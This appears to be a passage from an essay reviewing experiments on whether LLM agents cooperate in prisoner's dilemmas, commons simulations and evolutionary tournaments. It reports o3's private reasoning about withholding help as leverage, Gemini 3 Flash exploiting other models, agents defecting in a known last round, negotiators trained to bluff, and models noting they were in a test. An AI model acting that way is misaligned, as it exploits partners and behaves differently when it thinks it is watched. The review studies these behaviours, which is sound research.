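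*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly over ten rounds. Thinking made little difference to how often two of them cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5 per cent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.8 per cent with it. Differences between companies were far larger. The four larger Claude models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5 per cent of the time.

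Both comparisons have flaws. Models with thinking switched off could still explain their choice in writing as they made it, so Affonso's pairs only compare more reasoning with less. The larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played one another, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups. Even so, the pairs within one model fit the Claude row in Li and Shirado's table, and thinking for longer changes cooperation much less than the choice of model does.

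Lower cooperation can also mean that a model understands the game better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. Recent reasoning models cooperated almost every time, while older models without reasoning were less consistent. The older models may therefore have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma partly because they misunderstood the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training.

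Agents that reason do not always choose the action with the best payoff, and OpenAI's o3 is one example. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything themselves, and unconditional help was the best policy. Yet 39.3 per cent of o3's private thoughts contained reasoning about withholding help or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. All three models can reason at length, but o3 treated the task as a market. An agent's choice depends on how it interprets the situation before it starts to calculate.

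### How much depends on the set-up

The wording of the goal strongly affects how much agents cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where the prompt gave no goal, but in only about half of its choices when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points and had it reason step by step. Some behaviour is more stable. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the parameters of their game and rewrote the prompt as a story. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale.

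How much of the past an agent can see may matter just as much. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout answered without written reasoning and cooperated 0.7 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds, 99.3 per cent when it saw three, and never when it saw five. A stable disposition would not produce such jumps. When the models reasoned in writing, their cooperation declined more steadily as they saw more history, because they retaliated.

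The games are also famous, so a model's training data probably includes the textbook answer to a single prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect, and the finding that tit-for-tat does well in a repeated one. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is why their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso replaced the names of the choices with neutral letters but kept the standard payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for cheating). The newer models did not play every famous game equally well. GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag in the stag hunt, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning did not improve tacit coordination.

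Short games also favour defection. Defecting in a single public goods game maximises a model's points, so it is poor evidence of how the model would treat a partner it expects to meet for years. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated more and began to defect later when the prompt stressed the long run.

Reading the models' reasoning does not fully resolve these doubts. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that models quite often wrote that they were in a test or simulation. One model treated a particular partner differently, but its written reasoning did not clearly explain why.

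### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Some researchers have tried to steer agents' reasoning rather than add more of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model live off a shared resource and decide each month how much to take. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when the prompt included a *universalisation* test, which asks an agent what would happen if everybody acted as it planned to.

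The wording of that prompt, given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), makes the result harder to interpret. Each agent was given a number and told that the resource would shrink if every agent took more than that. Suppose a lake is full at 100 fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month. Five agents can then take 50 fish in total, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. An agent that is given the figure of 10 doesn't have to work it out, so the prompt may have helped more by supplying the sustainable limit than by making the agents more ethical.

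Knowing the sustainable catch doesn't remove the temptation to exceed it. If one agent takes 15 fish while the other four take 10 each, the remaining 45 grow to 90, and the agents can restore the lake by taking 8 each the following month. Compared with taking 10 each month, the greedy agent ends up 3 fish ahead and each of the others 2 behind. Universalisation, or asking what would happen if everyone did the same, deters the greedy agent only if it cares about the answer for its own sake or thinks the others will reason as it does. Five agents running on the same model have some reason to think so, as in the argument for cooperating with a twin, but agents from five different companies have less.

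Piatti and colleagues also found that communication was essential to success in GovSim. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) later supported this finding. Its reasoning models never cooperated without help but coordinated perfectly once they could send non-binding messages without penalty. But messages are not always enough, as the simultaneous defections in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma showed.

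### Which agents spread

The experiments above mainly test reasoning within an episode. Tewolde and colleagues also studied what happens when people choose which agents to keep. They started with a simulated population divided equally among their six models. The models themselves never changed, but at each of 1,000 steps, those that earned more than average against the current population became more common and the rest became rarer.

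Tewolde and colleagues did this for single games and for three arrangements that can support cooperation. In the first, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In the second, players could hand their move to a mediator, a program that played by a rule known in advance, which depended on how many players used it. In the third, they could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

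The table gives average payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that agents get 0 if they all defect and 1 if they all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the remaining cooperation in single games but made cooperation almost universal under the other arrangements. GPT-4o did badly in both cases. In single games it cooperated with models that exploited it, and under the other arrangements it chose erratically, sometimes randomising to stay unpredictable. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning at first scored 1.14, more than it could earn if everyone cooperated, so it must have been profiting at other models' expense. Its score fell to 1.00 as the models it could exploit became rare.

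This is the best evidence here that competition can favour cooperative agents, but it depends on who the partners are. When agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, the equal mix scored only 0.32, and a fuller record lowered the score to 0.23. That setting may resemble a large market more closely than repeated meetings with one partner do, but Tewolde and colleagues had no sensible way to simulate selection in it.

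The repeated game also had no known last round, whereas Affonso's models knew which of their ten rounds was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Affonso thinks the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they don't reason backwards from the last round.

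Whatever the explanation for this restraint, selection would work against it. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the tram upkeep, so an agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and then defects would score higher than one that always cooperates with such a partner.

| | Against an agent that cooperates to the end | Against an agent that defects in the last round |
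|---|---|---|
| Cooperates to the end | 30 | 27 |
| Defects in the last round | 32 | 28 |

The agent that defects in the last round earns more against either partner, so agents like it would spread. Once they were common, an agent that defected in the last two rounds would earn 30 against one of them, and its strategy would spread too. Selection could therefore eliminate cooperation one round at a time, even if no agent reasoned backwards from the end. An agent that refuses to exploit the last round has a competitive advantage only if partners can recognise it beforehand and prefer to deal with it. Gauthier's constrained maximisers need the same condition.

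In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, partly so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them in hostile populations. With the tram payoffs, retaliation can't sustain cooperation if a match is more likely than not to end after each round, so an agent that keeps cooperating under those conditions mostly raises its opponents' scores.

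These company styles did not last. In Affonso's later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative of the 25 models, and the newer Gemini models were among the more cooperative. A result about "OpenAI's models" or "Google's models" therefore applies only to the generation tested.

In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) let strategies pass between generations. In each round, a donor could give away some of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. The best-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents received advice based on earlier strategies. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, various social norms emerged. The prompt told the agents that only the top half would survive, so the experiment combines selection with reasoning. An agent that gives away 1 unit loses 1 while a rival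 gains 2, so the gap between them shifts by 3 in the rival's favour. An agent that cares only about surviving therefore has a reason to give little, whatever its disposition.

Which agent people copy also depends on whether they compare individual or group scores. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 earned the most, so an owner who copied the highest earner would choose it. Comparing whole groups would lead the owner to GPT-4o instead, because its groups gained five times as much as o1's. A firm that runs all the agents on a project has reason to compare groups, but a customer choosing a single agent to deal with strangers sees only that agent's results.

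### Training on the results

Researchers have done less direct study of training than of the other two channels. Liu and colleagues' negotiators learned to bluff and hold out when rewarded for their own profit, while Luo and colleagues' agents learned restraint under a different reward. The researchers chose the reward in both cases, and neither study shows how several profit-seeking agents would behave after training against one another for a long time.

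The history of commercial models is only weak evidence about whether competition between companies steadily erodes cooperative values, as some pessimists expect of competition in general. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. If competition had that effect, cooperation should have fallen at both companies. But the OpenAI comparison moves from a "mini" model to an even smaller "nano" one, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Customers have also mostly bought these models to write, answer questions and program, so how a model plays a prisoner's dilemma has probably had little effect on its sales.

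That could change as people buy agents to bargain and trade for them. If a model won better prices, more people would buy it, and its developer would have more money and negotiation records to train the next version. That version would then face rivals shaped in the same way. None of these experiments lets real customers choose between agents and then trains new agents on the results, so none tests the three channels together.
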